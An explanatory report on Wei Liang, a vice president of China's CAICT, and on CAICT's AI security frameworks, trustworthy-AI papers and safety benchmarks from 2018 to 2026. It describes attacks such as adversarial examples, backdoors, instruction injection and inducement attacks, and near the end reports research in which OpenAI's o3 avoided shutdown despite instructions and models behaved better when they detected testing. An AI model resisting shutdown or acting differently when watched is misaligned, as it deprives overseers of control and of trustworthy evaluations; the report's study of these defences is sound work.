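# Wei Liang of CAICT on AI Security Testing and Industry Safety Commitments

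## Who Wei Liang is and what CAICT does

Wei Liang (魏亮; Wei is the family name) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT writes guides on AI security for Chinese companies and tests Chinese AI models for safety. It also houses the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). In December 2024, the AIIA launched a voluntary safety pledge, which 17 Chinese companies endorsed.

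The post matters because CAICT sits between the ministry and the companies. When Chinese policy calls for safe or trustworthy AI, CAICT does much of the work of determining what companies should check and how. It is less clear how much of this work Wei Liang does himself. The AI Security Framework (2020), CAICT's guide for companies on protecting AI systems, lists him first among its authors, but most of his public record concerns telecommunications. CAICT also publishes a lot on AI without naming him, and its positions alone are not evidence of his views.

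### Career

The main public biography of Wei Liang is a short speaker profile, *Wei Liang*, on a website of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). He graduated from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and is a professor-level senior engineer, the top grade for engineers in China. He has researched communication networks, cloud computing and big data, including industry and policy questions in those fields. He has been responsible for research under the National Key R&D Program, one of the state's main science funds, and under a special project for the industrial internet, the Chinese term for connecting factory machines and supply chains to networks. UNIDO also mentions national, provincial and ministerial awards but does not name them.

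Those research fields do not include AI or security, and the profile does not say when he became vice president. He had the job by December 2023, when the organisers of a Chinese technology fair, CHTF (2023), introduced him as CAICT's deputy head. UNIDO still gave him the title for a BRICS panel in September 2025. It is uncertain whether he held it at the end of 2026. The heading of the UNIDO profile also puts "Vice President" next to the China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre, a Beijing body for joint AI work among the BRICS countries. That could be a second post or the organisation he came to represent.

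His present duties are uncertain too. Deputy heads of Chinese institutes normally each supervise a set of departments, and it is unclear whether Wei Liang's set includes security. The best evidence that it might is the 2020 framework *人工智能安全框架* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which names CAICT's Security Research Institute as the lead organisation and lists 魏亮 first in a drafting group of 27. The list gives no job titles and does not match names to employers, and outside organisations, including Baidu and Tencent, took part in the drafting. Identifying the first author as the vice president therefore rests on the name and on CAICT's leading role. That inference seems safe enough, but the evidence does not support concluding that he ran the Security Research Institute or worked in it.

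Two other people are easy to mistake for CAICT's Wei Liang. One is a Wei Liang at China Telecom's Beijing Research Institute, whose family name is Liang, not Wei. He has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used to work for Huawei, and is the first author of Liang and Sun's work on how telecom operators can use AI. His co-author, Sun Mingjun, works at CAICT, which makes the mix-up more likely. The other is Wei Li, deputy director of CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute, who is profiled in MWC Shanghai's conference biography *Wei Li*.

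### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT dates from 1957, according to the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. It was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and much of its work is still telecommunications research. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology* lists AI as one of eleven research fields, along with mobile networks, smart manufacturing, connected cars, and "cyber and information security".

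CAICT is subordinate to MIIT, and some people work for both. *Wang Jian*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lists Wang as both deputy director of CAICT's international cooperation department and head of the general office in an MIIT secretariat.

New America's *Profile* (2018), by a US think tank, called CAICT more than a think tank for the ministry because it also has regulatory roles. In practice it does four kinds of work:

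- It advises. Xin Yongfei, vice director of CAICT's policy and economics department, did research projects for MIIT and for the state planning commission and took part in making the industrial policy Made in China 2025, as ITU's *Xin Yongfei* records.
- It drafts standards. Wei Li leads a cloud computing group in the China Communications Standards Association and, according to MWC Shanghai, has written more than 50 standards. New America found CAICT experts in working groups of TC260, China's committee for information security standards.
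- It tests and certifies. China Telecommunication Technology Labs is its brand for this. CAICT was a key technical certifier in the government's 5G trials, and it is one of the outside organisations that may take part in security reviews of network products under China's Cybersecurity Law.
- It runs industry alliances. ITU's *Liu Duo* shows how far the roles can overlap: Liu, who became CAICT's president in 2016, also chaired the country's industrial internet alliance and was vice chair of the standards association.

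ION-2030, an industry group for optical networks that started work in Beijing in September 2026, is a recent example of how CAICT works with the ministry and companies. Zhu (2026), in *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声*, reported that CAICT led the preparations under the guidance of an MIIT department. The members include China's big network operators and the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Their first task is to agree on a single technical route for the country. The companies then develop equipment along that route, and the group presents China's position in international standards talks. CAICT takes part in every step, as the ministry's research arm and as a core member of the group. In AI, AIIA is the alliance that brings the companies together.

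This has advantages, since an institute that tests equipment all year knows which requirements companies can meet and can tell the ministry before a rule comes out. The obvious weakness is that CAICT can end up marking companies against criteria it helped write, while it runs the association they belong to and answers to a ministry whose job is to make the industry grow. These ties don't prove that any given test result is wrong, but they do mean that a CAICT test of a Chinese model falls short of an independent audit.

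New America argued in 2018 that CAICT also published white papers to help MIIT stake a claim in new technologies while other parts of the party-state competed for influence over standards. It also wrote that senior CAICT leaders present MIIT's view in their articles and editorials. Even a speech under Wei Liang's own name may therefore state the ministry's position, and one such speech would not be enough to establish that he personally holds it.

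### The AI alliance

AIIA is an alliance for the whole AI industry, and safety is part of its work. Its safety governance committee has its own panel of experts. *专家会员*, a list of experts published by the cloud security association CSA Greater China, names Bao Chenfu as one of the panel's deputy heads. Bao also chairs the security technology committee at Baidu, the search and AI company. So people from the companies that make the models also help steer the alliance's safety work. They know the systems, and they have an interest in rules they find acceptable.

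AIIA's secretariat is at CAICT, so it is often hard to tell the alliance's work from the institute's. For years the two have jointly published a list of ten keywords for the AI industry. CAICT's *2026人工智能产业十大关键词报告* (October 2026) sums up the year in its foreword as one of "accelerating diffusion". It says that attention used to go mainly to the upper limit of what models can do, and that it now matters more whether those abilities can spread at a bearable cost and in a trustworthy way. The report puts the risks of frontier models under its technology heading. This is an industry body's view of safety, that people and firms will adopt AI faster if they can trust it. CAICT and AIIA have also jointly run a series of safety tests, the AI Safety Benchmark, since April 2024.

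### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word in most of these titles is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security" in English. Safety is about accidental harm, such as when a medical chatbot that nobody has tampered with tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. Security is about attackers, such as someone who slips false examples into the chatbot's training data so that it recommends a particular drug.

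A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may deal with safety, security or both, so the translator has to choose how to render the word. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. New America translated the title of one CAICT paper as "Big Data Security" but described others as being about "AI safety and ethics". By convention, the 2020 framework is called a "security" framework in English and the 2024 pledge a set of "safety" commitments, though both Chinese titles say *anquan*. A reader who knows only the English names could easily think that CAICT had moved from security to safety.

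CAICT sees AI as different from its older security work. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the Chinese original of the report that ChinAI translated, compares AI *anquan* with the *anquan* of networks and data. CAICT argues that AI has more varied sources of risk, that its defences are still experimental, that it is harder to test, and that existing management rules do not fit it well. This is a fairly frank admission for an institute whose experience is in telecommunications, since it implies that the familiar methods for certifying a router or auditing a database will be of limited use with a language model.

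### Who speaks for CAICT on AI

Until September 2026, CAICT's most senior voice was its president, Yu Xiaohui. On 20 September the government announced that the State Council had appointed Yu a vice minister of MIIT (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长*, 2026). The government did not name a successor at CAICT in the notice. Three days later Yu opened a telecommunications exhibition in Beijing and urged the industry to study in advance how AI will transform communication networks (Zhou, *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*, 2026). He was speaking for the ministry above CAICT, whereas he made his older statements about AI as head of CAICT.

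Yu and Liu Duo both held Wei Liang's rank of vice president before becoming president of CAICT. Yu was a vice president and secretary-general of the industrial internet alliance in 2019, according to JSChina's *余晓晖 中国信息通信研究院副院长、工业互联网产业联盟秘书长* (2019), and had spent the 1990s working on network simulation, routing and traffic control. Liu was a vice president from 2011 to 2015. Their careers suggest that a vice presidency at CAICT can lead to the top of the institute and, in Yu's case, into the ministry itself, though two careers are limited evidence and don't predict Wei Liang's.

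Wei Kai (魏凯), head of CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, has the job at CAICT most obviously focused on AI. Because he and Wei Liang share a surname, statements by one could easily be attributed to the other. In September 2026 Wei Kai led a visit to AsiaInfo Security, a Chinese cybersecurity company, to discuss industry trends, the company's AI plans and safety governance, according to Jiemian News' *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026), which relayed the company's own account. Ao Li, another CAICT vice president, has spoken publicly about AI and insurance, so "a CAICT vice president said" is not enough to identify Wei Liang as the speaker.

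### The 2023 speech on 6G

Of Wei Liang's speeches, his keynote at the 25th China Hi-Tech Forum in late 2023 best shows his usual subject. CHTF's summary of it is almost entirely about mobile networks. Wei Liang said that China had more than 3.18 million 5G base stations at the end of October 2023 and led the world in internet access conditions. The price of a 5G module, the part that connects a device to the network, had fallen below 500 yuan (about $70), and he credited the lower price with spreading 5G more widely.

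He then turned to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. He said it would keep the strengths of 5G, such as high reliability and large bandwidth, while further reducing transmission delay and adding what the industry calls immersive communication. Wei Liang expected 6G to support the integration of AI with the industrial internet, and he wanted China's future networks to combine with AI and big data to become more autonomous and automated.

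In both places, AI is something that networks carry or use. The summary doesn't mention the risks of AI models, testing them or protecting them from attack, three years after the AI Security Framework was published with his name first on the list. The organisers' text is only a few paragraphs long, so he may have said more on the day.

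## 2018 to 2021: CAICT's first frameworks for AI security and trustworthy AI

Between 2018 and 2021, CAICT went from listing the dangers of AI to advising companies on how to protect their systems. It published a white paper on AI security in 2018, the AI Security Framework in 2020 and a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021. Of the three, only the framework is known to carry Wei Liang's name. No speech, interview or article by him about AI is known from these years.

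### The 2018 white paper

CAICT's Security Research Institute published its AI Security White Paper on 18 September 2018, according to the reference list of *人工智能安全*, a Chinese book on the subject. The excerpts in *Translation* (2019), from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, credit the ideas to "the project team" and name no individuals. Nothing in them connects Wei Liang with the paper.

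CAICT sorted the risks of AI into six groups:

- Network: security holes and backdoors in infrastructure and in learning frameworks (the software libraries that developers use to build models), and attackers who use AI themselves.
- Data: bias in the training data, tampering, and leaks of private information.
- Algorithms: design errors, and "black box" models whose decisions nobody can explain.
- Information: the use of AI to spread content, and harmful content in smart products.
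- Society: structural unemployment, damage to ethics, and physical injury.
- National security: threats to the military and the political system, for instance through AI that influences public opinion.

CAICT expected trouble in networks and data to spill over into society and national security as AI merged with the rest of the economy.

CAICT used the term AI *anquan* to cover the use of AI for security as well as AI's risks. Its examples of security uses ranged from intrusion detection and credit checks to censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. In its follow-up on data, *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), CAICT reported that it had trained a system to recognise pornographic, violent and terrorist content with an accuracy above 97%. It also conceded that China had concentrated on using AI for security, while research on preventing AI's own data risks lagged behind.

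In its 2018 recommendations on testing, CAICT proposed that research institutes, companies and assessment bodies first write standards. They would then build shared libraries of test samples and a set of test tools, and finally a public platform for AI security testing and certification. CAICT also wanted third parties to be able to assess AI products, which was work it could expect to get itself.

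### What the 2020 framework covers

Wei and colleagues wrote the framework under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau. The participants included Baidu, Tencent, the AI security start-up RealAI, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wei and colleagues believed that nobody in the world had yet published a security framework for AI, and that existing network security frameworks didn't fit. Companies were spending little on AI security and had few finished products to buy.

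Research was growing quickly, with much more of it on attacks than on defences. The authors' search of an academic search engine, a rough measure, found 28,700 papers on AI security risks from 2019, up from 3,170 in 2010, and 12,600 on defences, up from 1,570.

The framework covers "endogenous" security, which includes flaws in AI infrastructure and in how developers design a system, plus any loss of control that follows directly from those flaws. It leaves deliberate misuse mainly to the law and regulators, though a company should still check beforehand that its application has a lawful purpose. For example, a face-recognition lock that opens for a stranger in patterned glasses is in scope, but fraud using a voice-cloning program that works properly is mostly a matter for the police.

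The paper doesn't keep strictly to this distinction. One of its three worked cases is deepfakes, which are a problem of misuse, since the software usually does exactly what its user wants. The paper cites the case of a company head who lost €220,000 in 2019 to a caller with a forged voice, and it reviews methods for detecting fake images, video and sound, which are useful to a video platform.

The risk map divides an AI system's life into eight stages, taken from a project of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and matches each stage with its main risks.

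| Stage | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Inception | The purpose of the system breaks the law or social ethics |
| Design and development | Insecure infrastructure, weak algorithms, design errors |
| Verification | Testing is too thin to catch earlier faults |
| Deployment | Untrustworthy hardware or software, unauthorised access |
| Operation | Attacks on the system, and abuse of it |
| Continuous validation | Outdated test data hides faults that a system picks up as it keeps learning |
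| Re-evaluation | A revised purpose breaks the law or social ethics |
| Retirement | Incomplete deletion leaks personal data |

Most of the attacks appear under operation. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. An attacker can also copy a model by sending it many queries and studying the replies (model theft), or work out whether a certain person's data was in the training set (membership inference).

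### Six goals and four things to protect

Wei and colleagues drew their six goals from the ethics principles that governments and technology companies had published. An AI application should have a lawful purpose, work reliably under human control, and use data that is secure and accurate. Its decisions should be fair and its behaviour explainable, and after an incident it should be possible to trace what happened and who was responsible.

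These goals are easy to agree with. The framework is more practical where it assigns defences to the four parts of an AI application.

The first is the business logic, meaning the service built around the model. A company can slow theft of the model by limiting how often a user queries it, as the Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime did on their open platforms. It can also run several models for the same job, or set a "fuse" that hands control to a person or a fixed rule when the model's confidence in an answer falls below a threshold.

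The main defence for algorithms is to train the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Developers can also limit how much each user contributes to the training data. The authors cite four attempts in 2017 and 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. The authors also recommend watermarks against model theft. The developer adds a mark to a few training images and gives them all one chosen label. If a rival's model gives marked images the same label, it is probably a copy.

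To protect data, companies can add noise to it so that nobody can pick out an individual (differential privacy). They can also train a model jointly with other companies without sharing raw data (federated learning).

The platform is the underlying machine-learning software. The paper recommends searching its code for vulnerabilities and checking model files before loading them, since a malicious file can run arbitrary code. It notes that 360, one of its drafters, had found 24 of the 37 publicly listed vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Products from Baidu, Tencent and RealAI appear as examples throughout. The drafters had first-hand knowledge of the field, but they were also promoting their own products to potential customers.

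### The five levels of capability

A company can't do all of this at once, so the paper arranges the work in levels, adapted from the sliding scale of cyber security that Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the US training institute SANS, published in 2015. Each level builds on the one before, takes more effort and returns less for the money.

1. Secure architecture: the company designs security into the application from the start. It checks legality, hardens the model, protects the data, repairs the software and builds in fallbacks.
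2. Passive defence: it adds protection outside the application, such as a filter that looks for adversarial examples in the input.
3. Active defence: it has specialists who watch the running system, analyse incidents, respond to them and try to predict new threats.
4. Threat intelligence: these specialists collect and sort information about attackers and their methods, and use it to update the defences.
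5. Lawful countermeasures: the company traces an attack to whoever was behind it and takes legal action. The Chinese name for this level translates literally as "counterattack", but the authors limit it to self-defence by legal means.

Wei and colleagues thought that the technology of 2020 could support only secure architecture and passive defence. These two levels depend on hardening models, explaining them, protecting private data and detecting attacks, and researchers had made partial breakthroughs in these areas. Wei and colleagues said that universities and companies still had to develop the theory and technology for the other three levels.

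Their technical chapters explain the reasons more clearly. Specialists can do little about an attack they can't detect. Detecting model theft and membership inference had attracted little attention because few tools for such attacks were public. Incidents were also hard to trace, since ordinary security audits work poorly on a neural network whose decisions nobody can explain.

Even passive defence had large gaps. A method called Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors by calculating, for each label a model can give, the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to other inputs. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. According to the paper, the method needs a lot of computing power and fails when the backdoor has several targets or a large trigger.

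### A self-driving car on the five levels

The paper's most detailed case covers two attacks on self-driving cars. At the hacking contest GeekPwn in 2020, a competitor used a small, cheap jamming gun on a car's radar. The car failed to detect the obstacle in front of it and drove into it. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Baidu's security team stuck a specially made picture on the back of a vehicle, and the self-driving system no longer detected that vehicle.

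The authors group the car's defences by the part they protect. The defences can also be sorted by level using the authors' definitions, but they are spread unevenly across the levels.

Most of them belong to secure architecture. The manufacturer trains the vision model on adversarial examples, so that a strange picture on a bumper is less likely to fool it. The manufacturer also fits radar that changes frequency, which makes it harder to jam, and combines several sensors. If the camera misses the vehicle ahead, the radar may still detect it, and if someone has altered a road sign, the car can check it against a detailed map. When the system detects an attack it can't handle, the car switches to a safer mode or stops.

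Passive defence would catch the doctored picture on its way into the model. In one method the authors describe, a program makes a second copy of the image with fewer colours and smoother pixels, and the model classifies both. The model should still classify a normal picture of a truck as a truck after these changes. If the two answers differ a lot, the program treats the image as an attack. AdvBox, Baidu's security package for its self-driving system, includes a detector for adversarial examples, though the authors don't say which method it uses. Checking the digital signature on messages from other vehicles is also passive defence, because it lets the car reject forged ones.

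Active defence would require a team that monitors the cars on the road, notices that several have failed to detect the same kind of vehicle and works out why. With threat intelligence, the manufacturer might hear about the picture before anyone used it on its cars. The case includes neither, but it does include part of the last level, a recommendation for a tamper-proof recorder in the car. The example given is the Audi A8, whose recorder logs when control passes between driver and machine and keeps the data for six months. The recommendation is meant to settle liability after an accident, but the same record could help to trace an attacker.

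It is a good example of why one defence isn't enough. The paper doesn't report how often any of these measures stops an attack, so a manufacturer would learn what to install but not how much safer the car would be.

### Self-assessment and third-party assessment

Testing comes at the start, when a company asks whether the planned use is legal and ethical. Wei and colleagues say the company can assess the application itself, guided by standards and its own rules. Microsoft and the Chinese face-recognition company Megvii had set up ethics committees for this. An outside body can also assess the application, either from scratch or only on the points that the company's own review left in doubt. As a precedent, they cite a February 2020 European Commission proposal that public authorities or third parties should assess high-risk AI.

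Technical tests come later, mostly under passive defence. A robustness test for an image model might blur the pictures, change their brightness or add artificial fog, then measure how many the model still gets right. Another round uses adversarial examples. Fairness tests compare results for different groups of people, and data tests simulate an attacker trying to extract private information. Explainability was the weakest area, because no quantitative measure existed and people had to judge whether an explanation made sense.

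The framework was voluntary guidance and included no pass marks. It mentioned standards in progress, including one for testing face-recognition systems against adversarial attacks. In 2018 CAICT had mainly called for tests, but companies now had a list of things to test for and the names of some tools.

### Trustworthy AI in 2021

In July 2021, CAICT released a broader white paper at WAIC, as He (2021) reported for China Daily in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) names CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD, as its authors. Its preface doesn't mention Wei Liang.

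The two institutions wanted AI to be controllable and reliable, transparent and explainable. They also wanted it to protect privacy, make clear who is responsible, and respect diversity. They considered stability, explainability and fairness the core concerns. Much of this repeats the six goals of the 2020 framework, which was about how a company can protect its system. The white paper also covers why others should rely on that system.

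MacroPolo (2021), a US think tank's publication on China's economy, called the white paper China's first high-profile one on trustworthy AI and stressed how technical the subject is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation. According to its summary, the recommendations go beyond technology to include more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's.

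Unlike guidance, insurance could make careless companies pay more. Insurers pay for accidents, so they need to estimate how likely accidents are, which gives them a reason to ask for test results. Those results only help if the tests predict real accidents, and in 2021 there was little evidence that they did.

CAICT's advice in 2021 to be careful with research towards AGI was a change from 2018. DigiChina's excerpts show that it had then recommended international research to, among other things, move AI from specialised towards general intelligence, though it may have meant only models that can do more than one task.

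The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the paper in its policy database as a non-binding initiative, under the title *White Paper on Trustworthy AI*. The entry gives MIIT, not CAICT, as the responsible organisation.

### What chatbots changed

The 2020 framework suits models that give short answers to narrow questions, such as whether a face is the owner's, whether an object is a truck, or whether a customer will repay a loan. A tester can count such a model's mistakes. Wei and colleagues don't mention GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had presented about half a year before the framework came out.

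Some of their advice applies easily to chatbots. People can poison a chatbot's training data, steal the model or extract private information from it, and limits on queries still help. The advice on adversarial examples and the fuse fits badly. In 2020, an adversarial example meant a normal input with a small disturbance added, and the detectors look for that disturbance. Someone can talk a chatbot into ignoring its rules using ordinary sentences, which contain no such disturbance. The fuse is hard to apply because a chatbot can state something false very fluently, and it is hard to say when a person should take over.

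The line between flaws and misuse is also harder to draw. If a chatbot tells a user how to make a poison, the user is misusing it, but the model is also flawed because it should have refused. A framework that leaves misuse mainly to the law gives the company little help in making the model refuse such requests.

The authors warn in their opening chapter that a designer may give an algorithm the wrong objective, so that it harms its surroundings while carrying out its task. None of the defences they list deals directly with this problem, which became more important later.

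CAICT's examples were slow to change. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a CAICT presentation given four months after ChatGPT's release, Wang (2023) still illustrated the loss of trust in AI with Tesla accidents, deepfakes and a pair of glasses that had unlocked 19 phones. The only new example was that question-and-answer models can reveal personal information. The industry's safety pledge did not cover dangers from the most advanced models until the expanded version of July 2025, which 安全内参 (2025), a Chinese security news site, published in full.

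## 2022 to 2026: the risks of large models and CAICT's safety tests

Wei Liang has made no known public remarks since 2022 on the risks of large models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or on how to test them. CAICT's position on both comes from its reports, its tests and his colleagues' remarks.

### The risks CAICT sees

CAICT wrote its early reports on large models together with companies that build them. *大模型可信赖研究报告* (SenseTime and CAICT, 2023), to which Ant Group (a financial technology company), Alibaba and Baidu also contributed, listed these risks: security holes, privacy leaks, weak resistance to attack, bias and misuse. A year after ChatGPT, this was still close to the list CAICT had made for older kinds of AI.

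The next report added risks that are more specific to language models. In *大模型安全研究报告*, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT (2024) named three:

- Hallucination, when a model states something false as if it were true.
- Instruction injection, when an attacker slips in instructions that the model then follows against its owner's wishes.
- Easier cyberattacks, because a model can supply skills that an attacker lacks.

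They also expected large models to help defenders, since a model that can reason and plan tasks could take over some security work.

In December 2024 CAICT explained the sources of harm in more detail in its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). It said data can leak because the training data may contain private information that the developer failed to remove, or because users may type in personal details and company secrets. Harmful content can come from poisoned or badly labelled training data, or from someone manipulating a finished model. CAICT also worried that models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and cited OpenAI's warning about its o1 model.

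By January 2026 CAICT thought attackers had the advantage, because some attacks need only plain sentences and experts can automate others. Defenders have to protect the data, the model and the development process separately. CAICT compared this to replacing one wall with many pieces of a puzzle.

### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to many models to compare their results. CAICT and AIIA launched theirs in April 2024, and more than 30 organisations took part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Chinese companies register their models for the 2026 round, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results.

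The first version had two parts, one on content and one on attacks. For the content part, which tested how a model handles plain requests, CAICT collected more than 500,000 inputs on legal "red lines", information leaks and social ethics. For the attack part, which tested whether a model still responds safely when someone tries to trick it, CAICT collected more than 80 templates for manipulative prompts and dozens of methods that combine text with pictures.

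In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five areas: content, protection, applications, particular settings (such as an industry), and frontier risks (those of the most advanced models). By January 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than a million test items and covered over 30 types of risk.

Scoring depends on the kind of test. CAICT describes two checks for hallucination. One compares an answer with a reliable source or a stored correct answer. The other compares it with the user's input, since a summary can contain only true statements and still misrepresent the document. Harmful content is harder to score because somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. CAICT doesn't say in its January 2026 report whether people or another model make that decision.

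CAICT found that language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images in more than 30%. All 15 models in the results ChinAI reviewed were above 10%, though their rates varied widely. CAICT chose the test questions, so the rates in everyday use may be different.

ChinAI at first criticised the benchmark for covering fewer risks. The 2024 version had tested for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update covered only hallucination. In a later issue, ChinAI partly withdrew the criticism because it had missed CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code.

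### The July 2025 test of coding models

A coding model can write a program with a security hole that its user doesn't notice, or write malicious software for someone who asks for it. To test for these risks, CAICT took pieces of code from real open-source projects and turned them into risky examples. It then applied known attack methods to produce malicious requests. The resulting test set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 attack methods.

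In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium and two high. "Controllable" seems to be the best grade, since it comes before "low" in the list.

To grade a model, a tester marks each answer as safe or unsafe, calculates the percentage that are unsafe and compares it with fixed limits. ChinAI doesn't give CAICT's limits, which can change a model's grade. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 150 of 1,000 requests, or 15%, would be a medium risk if the limit for "low risk" were 10%, but a low risk if it were 20%.

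Averaging results across attack methods can also hide a serious weakness. If each method has the same number of questions, a model that always resists 12 of the 13 methods and always fails against the other has an average failure rate under 8%. That looks good, but an attacker needs only the one method that works. A tester could avoid this problem by grading each model on its worst result, but it is unclear whether CAICT does.

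CAICT graded some models as riskier than others, but a software company can't tell from the grades how often a "medium risk" model will write dangerous code.

### What CAICT found in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps can contain problematic content even when the answer does not. CAICT and Ant Group tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. According to ChinAI, CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

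It is a problem for a service that shows users the reasoning but filters only the final answer. Still, the 6% is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. If many of them were about sensitive subjects, 6% might be low. A model can also mention a sensitive subject while working out why it should refuse, as a developer would want.

CAICT also reported that the rate of harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under "inducement attacks", in which a user tries to coax the model into breaking its rules. A rise of 200% means that the rate tripled. A model that goes from 1 harmful answer per 100 requests to 3 has the same percentage rise as one that goes from 20 to 60, although the second gives harmful answers 20 times as often. From the percentage alone, we can tell only that the starting rate was no higher than a third, since tripling anything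 above that would give more than 100%.

CAICT's finding suggests that testing with polite questions is not enough, because that model would have looked much safer without the attacks. A reader would need the rates with and without attacks to judge the danger.

ChinAI also describes a weakness that researchers at Peking University found in R1. A short, harmless-looking question or random characters could make the model reason without stopping. An attacker could use this to waste a provider's computing power, and a test that only checks answers for harmful content would miss this weakness.

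### The five categories of 2026

For 2026 CAICT extended its tests well beyond the answers a model gives. ChinAI picked out one test from each of the five categories:

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI model itself | Whether coding models are safe and secure |
| AI platforms | Whether a platform for developing large models is trustworthy |
| AI applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
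| AI used for security | How well AI agents automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by operating other software. The agent test in the table measures how useful AI is to defenders, so a good result doesn't mean the agent is safe. The announcement gave few details, and the last test could be interpreted in several ways.

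No results from the 2026 round are known as of early December 2026, although CAICT had planned to finish testing in July.

### The governance report of January 2026

CAICT's governance report of January 2026 and the report that ChinAI dates to November 2025 are almost certainly different documents. ChinAI takes the ratings of the 15 coding models, the 6% and the 200% from the November report, and none of these is in the January one. The January report also mentions a draft rule published that same month, so CAICT can't have finished the text in November. The two are easy to confuse because their titles are similar and ChinAI covered both.

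The January report is a guide for companies. CAICT argues that they should combine management with technical protection during a model's development, deployment and use, instead of patching one problem at a time.

During development, a company should filter its training data, train the model to recognise unsafe requests and have a "red team" attack it before release. Before deployment, the company should also check the software around the model. CAICT's example is Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computers, which by default left a network port open with no password. Anyone who found the port could use the model or try to take data from it.

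For models in use, CAICT recommends three layers of filters. The first blocks forbidden words, the second tries to detect harmful intent in harmless-looking language, and the third limits what an agent may do without a person's approval. China's Postal Savings Bank combines the first two, checking inputs and outputs with a word filter and a small model. CAICT also describes a mining system that checks the model's decisions against fixed safety rules, so a wrong instruction shouldn't reach the machinery even if the model gives it with high confidence.

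CAICT also addressed loss of control, which its 2020 framework had covered only briefly. It cited an experiment by Palisade Research, a US safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials, despite an instruction to allow it. It also cited research suggesting that some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. If so, a model could score well on a benchmark but act differently with real users. CAICT suggested disguising tests as ordinary work and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

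These are mostly suggestions from foreign research. CAICT gives no results of its own from such tests in the report, so it has published the least evidence for its newest concerns.

### What the national standard requires

The benchmark is separate from China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud are among the organisations that drafted the standard, but CAICT is not. The standard mainly concerns services that could influence public opinion, and supports the system under which companies register them with the authorities.

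The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

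To assess a service, a company needs three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks, with no fewer than 50 for each type of prohibited content and discrimination and 20 for each of the others.
- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.
- At least 500 questions that it should not refuse, including ones on China's political system, history and culture.

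The company has to update all three at least once a month. Without the third set, a model could pass by refusing everything. A model should refuse to explain how to incite violence, but it shouldn't refuse all discussion of Chinese history.

At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 listed risks. The rule applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so a company can't make an unsafe model pass by filtering its answers.

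This test is stricter than CAICT's grades because it has a public pass mark, but it is also narrower, and a model could do well on it and still write insecure code. The 31 risks don't explicitly include helping with cyberattacks or escaping control, though a broad heading such as national security might cover some cases. At least 850 of the 2,000 questions must be about prohibited content and discrimination.

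Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thought it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter rules, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### Objections to CAICT's tests

The most practical complaint is that most of the results are anonymous. A hospital choosing a model learns little from hearing that an unnamed one became three times as harmful under attack. But anonymity may make companies more willing to take part and to let CAICT publish bad results. Publishing results this way helps the industry learn about its common weaknesses, though it puts little public pressure on the worst company.

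Because entry is voluntary, a company that expects a bad grade can stay away, so the models in the 2026 round may be safer than Chinese models in general. The national standard partly addresses this, because companies must register public services. CAICT can also test models without an invitation when their makers let anyone download them, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu often do. It is unclear whether CAICT did so in July 2025.

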